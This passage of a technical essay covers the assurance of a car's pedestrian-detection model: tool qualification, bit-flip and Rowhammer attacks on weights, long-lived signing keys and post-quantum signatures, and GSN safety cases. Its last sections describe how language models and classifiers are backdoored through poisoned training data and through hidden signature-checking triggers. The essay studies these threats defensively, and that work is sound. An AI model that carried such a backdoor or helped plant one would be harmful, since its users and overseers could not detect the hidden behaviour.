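| The compiler gives a different file each time | Doesn't work | Works | Works, but only for the file tested |

Re-deriving the detector can catch small alterations that testing on 50,000 images might miss, while testing can catch mistakes that a rebuilder would repeat. An attested converter is worth the effort mainly for the compilation step, if the compiler's output varies.

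### Tool qualification

Safety standards already cover tools that could introduce errors into a product. DO-330, the companion to the aviation software standard DO-178C, explains how to qualify a tool when engineers rely on its output without checking it. A model converter produces part of the aircraft's software, so it belongs to the group of tools with the strictest requirements. Those requirements increase with the criticality of the software.

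Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, engineers judge whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error and how likely they are to notice the error. If they would almost certainly notice, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, they may have to test the tool, assess how its developer built it, or show that it has worked reliably in similar projects.

EASA applied the same principle to AI-based tools in its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. It said tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. The detector's converter isn't necessarily an AI tool, but the carmaker could use the same reasoning.

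It is hard to decide what counts as full verification. Passing 50,000 tests doesn't show that the converter handled every weight correctly, since a mistake in a part of the network that rarely matters might not affect the result for any of those images. Running the same converter again and getting a matching file doesn't rule out bugs in the converter either. If two separately written converters produced the same file, that would be much stronger evidence, but they would have to round identically at every step. For that, the carmaker would need something like Valot and colleagues' level 3 specification.

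If the carmaker can't get such a match, qualifying the converter seems the safer choice. The effort would be worthwhile over several releases, but the qualification applies to a particular version of the converter used in a particular way. So an update to the quantizer needs a change review even if the detector's weights stay the same.

### Weights that change in memory

The car can verify the device binary at startup and still run different weights later, because bits in memory can flip. Memory chips (DRAM) hold each bit as an electrical charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it, typically every 64 milliseconds. A worn cell or a stray particle can flip a bit by accident. *ROBBIN* (2026) explains how an attacker can also cause flips with Rowhammer, which disturbs cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Modern chips counter this by refreshing the neighbours of heavily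 used rows, but researchers keep finding ways around the protection.

The effect depends on which bit flips. An 8-bit weight with bits b₇ to b₀ has the value

w = (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀) × Δ,

where Δ is the distance between levels. With Δ = 1/127, a weight at level 3 is about 0.02. Flipping its lowest bit moves it to level 2, which will hardly ever matter. Flipping the highest bit moves it to level −125, or about −0.98. A 32-bit weight can fare much worse, because a single flip can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. Quantization therefore limits the damage from one flip, although an attacker who knows which weights matter most may need only a few.

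*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that corrupted weights affect every later result. The detector would keep making the same mistakes until the car reloaded the file. The paper also cites demonstrations of Rowhammer attacks on models in ordinary and GPU memory.

Error-correcting memory is the usual first defence against flipped bits. A common type corrects one wrong bit in each 64-bit word and detects two. It handles isolated faults well, but according to *BARE-AI* (2026), clusters of flips can evade simple codes.

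The car can also hash the weights again while it is driving. At Infineon's rate of about 0.4 seconds for 25 MB, a check every 10 seconds would keep the security hardware busy 4% of the time. At 50 km/h, the car would travel up to about 140 metres between the starts of two checks. The check has to read the copy the accelerator is using, because a clean copy elsewhere in memory would pass even if the one in use had been altered.

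*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites several designs meant to need fewer resources or less time. RADAR divides the weights into groups, stores a 2-bit check value for each and sets a group's weights to zero if its check value changes. A 2-bit value can miss some changes, and setting weights to zero makes the detector differ from the one the carmaker tested. HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers where flips would do the most harm. DeepDyve, which *ObfusBFA* (2025) cites, compares the main network's answers with those of a much smaller one and repeats the calculation if they disagree.

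BARE-AI instead uses the AI chip's built-in performance monitors, which aren't exposed to attack the way the weights are. They may detect a fault between two hash checks, but they can't confirm that the weights are exactly right.

For the carmaker, regular hashing with error-correcting memory is probably the best combination, because both leave the tested detector unchanged. When a check fails, the car should switch off automatic pedestrian braking, save the time of the failure and the locations of the changed bits, then reload the weights from storage and check them again before switching the braking back on. It should save these details before reloading because the reload erases the only evidence of whether a worn chip or an attacker changed the bits.

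## Keys and signers over product lives of decades (from 2024)

Reloading the weights from storage helps only if the car can still trust the key it uses to check them. If the carmaker signs release 1.1 in 2027, the last car to run it may stay on the road until 2042, and an airliner delivered in 2027 could still be flying in 2057. By then the engineers who approved the release will have left, the company may have a new owner, cryptographers may have broken the signature algorithm, and a thief may have copied the key.

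### Broken hash functions

MD5 dates from 1992, the same year as DO-178B. Cryptographers published the first collisions in 2004, and in 2008 a team with about 200 PlayStation consoles used a collision to forge a certification authority's certificate. In 2012, Microsoft was still running a service that signed certificates with MD5 to issue licences for remote desktop software. That year, researchers discovered Flame, a spying program found mainly on computers in the Middle East, whose makers had exploited the service.

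1. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was a harmless licence, and the other could sign Windows software.
2. They asked the service to sign the licence, after predicting the serial number and the exact time it would insert.
3. They copied Microsoft's signature from the licence to the other certificate, where it verified just as well.
4. They signed Flame with the second certificate, and Windows computers accepted it as an update from Microsoft.

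Flame's makers could exploit a collision from outside Microsoft because the service let them choose most of what it signed.

SHA-1 followed a similar course. Cryptographers described an attack in 2005. In February 2017, a team from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first collision, which took about nine quintillion hash computations. By 2020, researchers could produce the kind of collision that Flame needed for less than $100,000.

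The warnings came eight years before the discovery of Flame and twelve years before the SHA-1 collision. Those are long periods for a website, but a car built in the year of either warning could still have been on the road when the attack became practical.

An MD5 digest that an honest engineer recorded in 1998 can still reveal an outsider's changes, because nobody has found a practical way to make a second file that matches a given MD5 digest. For new archives, the carmaker can record a SHA-3 digest beside each SHA-256 digest. The two functions have quite different designs, and an attacker would have to find one pair of files that collides under both.

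### Leaked boot keys

In 2023, a ransomware gang stole data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published it. Binarly, a firmware security company, found signing keys in the files, including Intel Boot Guard keys for more than a hundred products. Boot Guard is a form of secure boot in which the computer maker burns the hash of its key into the chipset. MSI couldn't change that hash in computers it had already sold, so anyone with the leaked keys could sign firmware that those computers would accept.

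Binarly reported a different failure, PKfail, in July 2024. AMI, which supplies firmware to many computer makers, had included a test key in its sample code, in a certificate labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Several manufacturers shipped the key anyway, in several hundred models. Someone had posted the private half on GitHub, protected by a four-character password. The oldest affected firmware dated from 2012, so the mistake went uncorrected for twelve years. Manufacturers could replace this key with a firmware update because it was in rewritable memory.

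A carmaker could easily repeat the PKfail mistake. Its camera supplier might deliver a development board with a sample key, and an engineer in a hurry might copy the settings into production. The factory can prevent this by reading the key's hash from each finished computer and comparing it with the approved value.

### Offline roots and threshold signing

To limit the damage from a stolen key, the carmaker can arrange its keys in a hierarchy.

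- The root key signs only certificates for the keys below it. It stays in a hardware security module (HSM) in a vault, without a network connection, and staff use it perhaps once a year.
- An intermediate key covers detector releases and lasts about five years.
- A release key signs each new detector and lasts a year or two.

If a thief steals the release key, the carmaker uses the intermediate key to certify a replacement and revokes the stolen one, so the cars don't need a new root.

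The root still needs protection from its own keyholders. With threshold signing, the carmaker might give keys to five people and require any three of them to sign. A thief would have to rob or bribe three people. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given day, the chance that fewer than three are available is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Sigstore also had five keyholders sign its root of trust in 2021, as Nesbitt notes. In Uptane's version of this method, each person adds a separate signature. Signers can instead split one key into shares that together produce a single ordinary signature, which even an old chip can check. Engineers have split RSA and elliptic-curve keys this way for years, but the techniques are less mature for ML-DSA.

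The carmaker also has to replace the root while it is still secure. In Uptane, the old keyholders and the new ones both sign the new Root metadata, and a car that has missed several replacements verifies each one in order. This works well for a car that has been off the road for six years, unless someone has broken the old algorithm in the meantime. An attacker could then forge the next replacement, and the car could not detect the forgery. The carmaker should probably require owners of such cars to visit a workshop.

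A root key whose hash is burned into a chip limits everything that depends on it. Some chips have room for several root hashes and can disable them one at a time, which helps if one key is stolen. But the read-only code that checks the signature supports only the algorithms its designers included, so if the algorithm the keys use is broken, all the spare keys fail too. NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". It told operators of national security systems to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

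### The December 2026 statement

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on the weaknesses their researchers had found. It doesn't name any affected scheme, but it says NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, which means a patch to a signing library wouldn't remove them. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

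A carmaker therefore can't tell from the statement whether its own keys are at risk. The best public clues point to P-256, the most widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities that use P-256 keys.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA tolerates RSA-2048 for old equipment but not P-256, even though NIST's tables rate P-256 as equal to RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys. Garrett suggests that either P-256 is now weaker than RSA-2048, or the NSA knows of no equipment that supports P-256 and nothing better. Chrome's decision favours the first explanation, since the browser will keep trusting authorities with RSA-2048 keys.

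The cost of an attack is even less certain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests this could describe an attack that is barely practical and that few organisations can afford. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, also infers that an attack is expensive, because Chrome will still accept individual websites' P-256 keys. An authority's key is worth far more to an attacker, since it can vouch for any site.

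By Hurst's reasoning, a key is a more attractive target the more it signs for and the longer it stays in use. A carmaker's root key may control a million cars for fifteen years, so it would be among a well-funded attacker's first targets. If that key uses P-256, it should be the carmaker's first priority, even though nobody outside a small group knows whether the attack exists in usable form.

### Post-quantum signatures

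NIST published its first post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, as do LMS and XMSS, two older schemes that NIST approved in 2020.

LMS is built from keys that each sign once.

1. The signer picks 34 secret random numbers and hashes each one 255 times. The 34 results form the public key.
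2. To sign a file, the signer computes its 32-byte digest and adds a 2-byte checksum. Each of these 34 bytes has a value b between 0 and 255.
3. For each byte, the signer reveals the number reached after b hashes.
4. The verifier hashes that number another 255 − b times and checks that the result matches the public key.

A forger can move forward along a chain by hashing but can't go back. Raising any byte of the digest lowers the checksum, so the forger would have to go back along another chain. To sign many files, the signer joins up to about a million such keys in a Merkle tree, whose root is the long-term public key.

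However, the signer must never use a one-time key twice. Two signatures from the same key reveal two points on each chain, and a forger can start from the earlier one. An HSM restored from last month's backup could reuse a month's keys without anyone noticing. NIST therefore requires LMS and XMSS keys to stay inside the hardware that created them. The carmaker can't copy such a key to a spare HSM, so it has to split the tree among several HSMs at the start, and enough of them must last until 2042.

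SLH-DSA avoids this record-keeping by choosing from so many keys that the chance of dangerous reuse is negligible, but its signatures are much larger. The table shows how many messages each signature would fill on a classic CAN network, which carries 8 bytes per message.

| Scheme | Signature size (bytes) | CAN messages | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 64 | 8 | Elliptic curve |
| P-384 | 96 | 12 | Larger elliptic curve |
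| RSA-2048 | 256 | 32 | Factoring |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 48 | Factoring |
| LMS, about a million signatures | 1,772 | 222 | Hash function |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 414 | Lattice |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 579 | Lattice |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 | 982 | Hash function |

These sizes don't matter for the detector, because even the SLH-DSA signature adds only 0.03% to a 25 MB file. Checking an LMS signature takes about 4,300 short hashes on average, roughly the work of hashing a 280 KB file, and existing chips have fast hardware for hashing. The sizes matter more for small controllers with a few kilobytes of spare memory, and for messages between cars, which have to be short and frequent. The public keys are less of a problem, since the chip can store a 32-byte hash of the key and receive the full key with the software.

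ML-DSA is also the least certain of the new schemes over several decades. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. No production system used HAWK, and ML-DSA relies on a different lattice problem. In December, Anthropic also published theoretical results on lattices, though Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated. Valsorda finds the theoretical results mildly reassuring because they show that the laboratories have been attacking ML-DSA and found nothing worse.

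A hash-based scheme looks like the safer choice for a root that must last as long as the car. The read-only boot code needs few signatures, so LMS would work, and its security depends on a hash function that the car relies on anyway. ML-DSA suits Uptane's director, which signs instructions for each car on demand. With LMS, signing for a million cars could use up a whole tree in one update campaign.

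The carmaker could also sign each release twice, with ML-DSA and RSA-3072, and have the car require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both schemes. If the car accepted either signature alone, the attacker would need to break only the weaker one.

### Cars that can't change their boot key

Many chips already in use can't run these schemes at boot. Garrett gives the example of TPMs, the security chips in PCs. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. He estimates that extracting a private key from one costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong key in an ordinary file. He can't complete the comparison because the cost of breaking P-256 isn't public.

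Suppose the boot code in the carmaker's 2024 cars accepts only P-256 signatures. The carmaker could send an update that makes the running software require an ML-DSA signature on every later release. The carmaker would also have to remove the old update keys, because, as Valsorda writes of authentication generally, a system is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchors remain. A remote attacker with a forged P-256 signature could then no longer install a backdoored detector through the update system. Someone who could write directly to the camera computer's memory could still replace the bootloader and everything after it.

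Cars that check their firmware with a message authentication code (MAC) are better off, since MACs don't use elliptic curves. The simple AES-128 units that German carmakers specified in 2009 may therefore outlast some of the more expensive public-key hardware. Anthropic's July 2026 work also included a new attack, but only on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real cipher.

Replacing the computers would solve the problem completely. At an assumed $300 per car, including labour, a million cars would cost $300 million, and the carmaker would have to retest the detector on the new hardware. That seems hard to justify for an attack that needs physical access to each car, but the case for replacement would be stronger if researchers found a remote way to write to the boot memory.

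### Official migration dates

NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out the US timetable. In NIST's usage, organisations may continue to use a deprecated algorithm if they accept the risk, but may not use a disallowed one.

| Date | Change | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must meet CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms | US national security systems |
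| 15 March 2027 | Chrome plans to stop trusting authorities with P-256 keys | Websites |
| By 2031 | Milestone for moving to post-quantum signatures | US federal agencies |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves | Organisations that follow NIST's standards |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows them | The same organisations |

According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the 2030 deprecation covers every approved key size, so a longer RSA key doesn't extend the deadline. The other dates come from EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) and, for the January deadline, EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). The NIST dates may change. Hurst reports that on 3 December NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms but gave no new dates.

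Hurst explains that browsers can move in fifteen weeks because each browser maker decides which authorities it trusts, most website certificates last 90 days and renew automatically, and every browser already accepts alternatives to P-256. The carmaker can also decide which keys its cars should trust, but those keys may last fifteen years and the boot code may accept only P-256. Hurst finds the same difficulty with digital driver's licences on phones, where 21 of the 24 unexpired root keys use P-256.

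None of these deadlines applies directly to the carmaker's update keys. But a car sold in 2027 with only an RSA or elliptic-curve root would still have seven years of use left when NIST disallowed those algorithms. Since carmakers choose chips several years before production, models planned for 2030 need post-quantum boot code now.

### Checking an old signature

New algorithms protect future releases, but an investigator in 2042 will still have to check a signature from 2027. The certificate will have expired, and the authority that issued it will probably have stopped publishing lists of revoked certificates from that period. If someone has also broken the algorithm, a forger in 2042 could produce a signature dated 2027 that verifies.

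The investigator needs evidence that the signature existed before any of this happened. A timestamping authority can provide it by signing the digest of the carmaker's record together with the current time. The authority's own key will age too, so the carmaker has to renew the evidence.

1. In 2027, the carmaker signs release 1.1. The authority issues timestamp T₁, which covers both the release and the signature. The carmaker archives the certificates and proof that nobody had revoked them.
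2. In 2033, before T₁'s certificate expires, a second authority issues T₂ over the release, the signature, T₁ and the archived certificates.
3. In 2038, cryptographers find a weakness in SHA-256. The carmaker hashes all the files again with a newer function and obtains T₃.
4. In 2042, the investigator checks T₃ with current tools. T₃ shows that T₂ existed in 2038, T₂ shows that T₁ existed in 2033, and T₁ shows that the signature existed in 2027.

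Each renewal has to happen while the previous timestamp is still reliable. If the carmaker forgets the 2033 renewal and someone breaks T₁'s algorithm in 2035, it can't repair the gap afterwards. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, covers the simple renewal in step 2 and the complete rehashing in step 3. A Merkle tree lets one timestamp cover thousands of releases, so simple renewal takes almost no work. Rehashing means reading the whole archive, which would take about 28 hours for 100 TB at 1 GB per second.

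The carmaker should timestamp its older records now instead of waiting until 2033. Any release that it signed with P-256 and never timestamped is easiest to defend before anyone can plausibly claim that someone forged the signature. The timestamp would need a different algorithm, such as RSA-3072 or ML-DSA.

Timestamps also limit the damage from a stolen key. If a thief copied the release key in June 2031 and the carmaker noticed in September, signatures with a timestamp from before June would remain valid.

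An entry in a transparency log can serve the same purpose, but the operator may shut the log down. The carmaker should therefore keep each entry, the digests that connect it to the log's root and a signed copy of the root. A widely published root doesn't need a signature. Surety, a US timestamping company, has printed a digest in the classified pages of the *New York Times* every week since 1995, so a forger would have to alter the copies of the newspaper in every library.

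A car's boot code usually has no reliable clock, so it checks the signature or MAC and ignores expiry dates. Auditors and investigators use the timestamps.

### Signers who move, merge or disappear

A well-preserved signature may name a company that no longer exists. The maker of the 2014 Jeep Cherokee was called Chrysler Group for most of that year, then FCA US, and has been part of Stellantis since 2021. An investigator who finds an old company name on a certificate needs records showing which company took over its duties. After a merger, the old company's root key can sign a certificate for the new owner's root key, which lets existing cars accept the new owner's updates.

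Insolvency is harder. Fisker, a maker of electric cars, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. A leasing company had agreed to buy about 3,000 of its cars, and Fisker then told it that the cars' data could not move to another company's servers. If the pedestrian detector's maker failed and nobody kept its keys, its cars would keep running release 1.1 with no way to receive a fix. But if a liquidator sold the keys to the highest bidder, the buyer could sign a release that changed when the cars brake.

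Threshold signing can avoid both problems. The carmaker could keep two of its five root keys and place the others with a law firm, a testing laboratory and the camera supplier. Any three keys would be enough to authorise a successor, and no single buyer could take control. The carmaker would need help from one outside keyholder each time it used the root, which is tolerable if that happens once a year.

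Individual signers leave much more often than companies fail. If Anna Weber signs release 1.1 under her own email address and leaves in 2029, the carmaker might give the same address to another A. Weber in 2031. Signing under a release role, with a key in an HSM and a separate record of who used it, avoids confusing the two people.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates make the question more pressing, because they identify a signer only by an email address or a build workflow. After an insolvency, anyone who bought the carmaker's lapsed web domain could receive email at Anna Weber's old address, log in and sign new files under it. These signatures would be mathematically valid and their log entries genuine, so a verifier has to check that each signature was made while the carmaker controlled the domain.

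Hosted build services create a similar dependence, because the certificate records a workflow's identity as a web address on somebody else's site. Google closed its code-hosting service, Google Code, in 2016, ten years after opening it. A signature that named a project there could still verify, but an investigator might be unable to find the workflow file or learn who had permission to change it.

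The carmaker should therefore keep a separately timestamped register of signers. Each entry would give a key or identity, the role it served, the people who could use it, what they were allowed to approve, and the dates their authority began and ended. For a build service, the carmaker should also archive the workflow file and the project's access settings. An investigator in 2042 could then see that the 2027 signature came from the perception team's release role, that Anna Weber was one of three people who could use it, and that her authority ended in March 2029.

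## How much signatures and attestations add to a safety argument

An investigator in 2042 can use the register of signers and the renewed timestamps to establish who approved release 1.1 and exactly which file they approved. But the carmaker has to argue that the detector is acceptably safe before it sells the first car, and signatures support only one step of that argument.

### The detector's safety case in GSN

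Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Engineers can attach assumptions to any of these, and a small diamond under a goal marks it as not yet supported.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made GSN patterns for machine learning. The AMLAS method has six stages: argument scope, safety requirements, data, model training, model verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system, the same kind of product as the carmaker's.

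The fragment below covers the step from the test results to the cars on the road. Its strategy is to show that the results are sound and also hold for those cars. "Binary" means the converted detector that the car's computer runs.

| Goal | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | On city streets below 50 km/h, the detector in each car misses at most 2% of pedestrians | G2 to G6 together |
| G2 | The tested binary misses at most 2% of the pedestrians in the test images | Signed test report, with digests of the binary and the test labels |
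| G3 | The binary in each car is the one the engineers tested | Factory record comparing each car's digest with the one in the test report |
| G4 | The car's computer gives the same results as the test computer | Tests on the car's own hardware |
| G5 | The test images represent the streets where the cars will drive | Data validation report |
| G6 | The binary has no dangerous behaviour that the test images fail to trigger | None yet (diamond) |

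Hashes and signatures mainly support G3. If the digest listed in the test report matches the digest of a car's binary, the measured miss rate applies to that car's detector. The report's signature would reveal any change to the listed digest. If the engineers had tested only the 100 MB model, G3 would fail.

AMLAS includes the claim that the test platform sufficiently represents the one in the product. This is close to G4, but Hawkins and colleagues leave it undeveloped. A carmaker using their pattern could put G3 beside that claim.

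G3 depends on five assumptions:

1. The test computer hashed the binary that it actually ran.
2. Nobody can make a different file with the same SHA-256 digest.
3. Only authorised people could use the signing keys, and the factory checks for the right signer.
4. The digest covers everything that affects the result, including the preprocessing code and the braking threshold.
5. The binary in the car's memory stays the same after the check at startup.

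The assumption about SHA-256 is by far the safest. A carelessly written script could easily violate the assumption about the test computer, for example by hashing the file in the release folder and then running an old copy from last week.

### Doubts that could defeat the argument

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could invalidate part of an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is good. According to *CoDefeater* (2024), which studies whether language models can help find defeaters, engineers have added them to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

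| Doubt | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| On a test track, cars with release 1.1 missed 10 of 100 pedestrians | Rebutting, against G1 | An investigation, and probably retraining |
| The test script may have hashed the wrong copy | Undermining, against the test report | Repeating the tests on a binary copied from a finished car |
| A thief may have used the release key | Undermining, against the signatures | Timestamps, and digests from a separate archive |
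| The brake controller may have an old threshold | Undercutting, between G3 and G1 | Comparing release numbers when the car starts |
| Someone may have poisoned the training data before anyone signed the model | Undercutting, between G2 and G1 | Evidence for G6 |

The carmaker can address the doubts about the script, the key and the threshold by keeping better records and adding checks, but more signatures would not help with the poisoned data.

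*Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a stricter way of writing safety cases, in which engineers search systematically for defeaters. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if a defeater remains unresolved, engineers have to treat the affected claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. The doubt about poisoned data would therefore leave G1 unsupported even if every signature verified.

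Assurance 2.0 also requires two claims for each piece of evidence, one about "something measured", such as that two digests match, and one about "something useful", such as that the car runs the tested binary. The engineers then have to cite a theory that justifies the step from the first claim to the second, here the collision resistance of SHA-256. The carmaker would have no theory to cite for a step from "the signature is valid" to "the training data was clean".

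### Working out the probabilities

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone altered the weights after signing and a 1% chance that someone poisoned the data before it. An altered file has a 0.1% chance of passing the signature check. A hash collision is far less likely than that, so the 0.1% mainly represents stolen keys and faulty verification software. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the two attacks never affect the same file and that an unaltered file always passes. Out of a million files:

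| File | Before the check | Passing the check | Share of passing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered after signing | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Poisoned before signing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.01% |
| Neither | 980,000 | 980,000 | 98.99% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 990,010 | 100% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(altered | valid) = 0.01 × 0.001 / 0.99001 ≈ 0.001%,

P(poisoned | valid) = 0.01 × 1 / 0.99001 ≈ 1.01%.

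A poisoned model passes verification just as a clean one does, because the signer hashed it after the poisoning. The share of poisoned files rises from 1% to 1.01% because the check removes other files from the total. If the two attacks were independent, the share would stay at 1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring how well evidence E distinguishes a claim C from its opposite. One of their formulas dates from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War:

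weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

A valid signature gives a likelihood ratio of 1 to 0.001, or 1,000 (a base-10 logarithm of 3), for the claim that nobody altered the file. It provides almost no evidence that the data was clean, because the likelihood ratio for that claim is about 1 (a logarithm of about 0).

A valid signature raises the chance that the file is both unaltered and clean from 98% to 98.99%, but only by making it more likely that the file is unaltered. Combining the two properties in a single claim can make the signature seem to be evidence that the model is clean. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example with playing cards. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but no more likely to be red. They therefore require separate support for each part of a combined claim.

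The signature roughly halves the total risk, from 2% to 1.01%. Improving the signature check would barely reduce the risk further, because even a perfect one would leave 1.01%. If the carmaker added a data review that caught nine out of ten poisoned datasets, the total would fall to about 0.1%.

These percentages are only illustrative, and a real carmaker would struggle to justify its own. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example on each side of the debate about using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were worried about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. The conclusion about signatures doesn't depend on the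 exact figures, because a signature would not reduce the chance of poisoning whether that chance was 0.1% or 5%.

### The argument for integrity evidence

The strongest reason to sign models is that all the other evidence is useful only if we know which model it describes. For example, a 100,000 km road test is of no use to a customer whose car has a different detector.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method puts this in numbers. A sideclaim is a condition that has to hold for a step in the argument to work, and they multiply confidence in the step by confidence in its sideclaim. Suppose the tests and data reviews make the carmaker 95% confident that the tested detector is good enough, but it is only 60% sure that the cars run that detector. Its confidence in the cars is

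0.95 × 0.60 = 57%.

With signed digests, the carmaker might be 99.999% sure that the cars run the right detector, and its overall confidence would be just under 95%. But no signature could raise that overall confidence above 95%, since the rest of the doubt is about the detector itself.

Signatures are also useful after a failure, even if the signed model was bad. Suppose an image supplier admits in 2029 that an intruder altered its pictures for three months. The carmaker can search its signed manifests for the affected images and find that release 1.1 used them but release 1.0 did not. It might then recall 400,000 cars instead of a million. The supplier's signature on its manifest shows who delivered the images, which matters if the companies dispute who should pay. If one of the cars has been in an accident, investigators can confirm that its binary matches the archived copy and then run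 experiments on that copy.

### The argument that signatures invite unearned confidence

The main objection is that people may mistake a valid signature for a safety result. A manager who sees a green tick beside "model verified" may well assume that somebody has examined the model. Some of the malicious software packages of 2026 had valid attestations, so their users faced the same problem.

A safety case can also make the problem worse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and notes that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to give an illusion of rigour. For example, a team could list thirty ways someone might tamper with the detector after signing and answer all thirty with the same signature check. The safety case would look thorough, and a reviewer might not notice if it omitted data poisoning.

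If people might misunderstand what a signature shows, it is better to word the claim narrowly than to stop signing. For example, "the binary in each car is the one the engineers tested" is hard to misunderstand, whereas "the model is verified" could mean many things.

### Why 250 documents matter

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs very little poisoned data to compromise a language model. This makes G6 more of a concern, since a reviewer would probably notice a large amount. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, with the aim of producing a model that would write normally until it encountered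 the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. For the models with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

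Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The number may be different for image detectors, which the study did not cover. If it were the same, the attacker would have to alter only 0.0125% of the carmaker's 2 million images, far too few to change the overall miss rate. The trigger might be a yellow umbrella with a particular logo. Even if that umbrella appeared in one ordinary street image in a million, there would be only about a 5% chance that the 50,000 test images included it. If they did, one extra missed pedestrian would hardly affect the result.

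### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A more thorough search might still find a backdoor of that kind, but some backdoors can escape any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model that decides on loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing the details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

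One of their methods works on any model and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a hidden check that looks in the input for a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. If the check finds one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Anyone else can test the model as often as they like, but to find a triggering input they would have to forge a signature. Seeing earlier triggering inputs doesn't help them make a new one. The proof covers only testing from outside, so someone who examined the model's weights might notice the extra check.

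In the other method, the attacker runs the agreed training program on clean data but replaces its random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. An inspector with the weights and the training data would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible to tell the resulting model from one trained with genuine random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, but not for deep networks like the pedestrian detector.

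A backdoor of this kind could get past a signature check, and the data manifest would still be accurate. An attestation that the approved program had trained on that data would also be accurate, unless it covered the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, that the company could prove it had drawn them properly, or that several servers could generate them together. Deriving the random seed from a hash of the dataset would have a similar effect. But these measures work only if the customer knows exactly which training program to ask for, and a carmaker that hires a supplier for its expertise usually doesn't.

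Goldwasser and colleagues showed that further training can fail to remove a signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to every input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes each input. If the necessary noise is too strong, the detector may stop recognising ordinary pedestrians.

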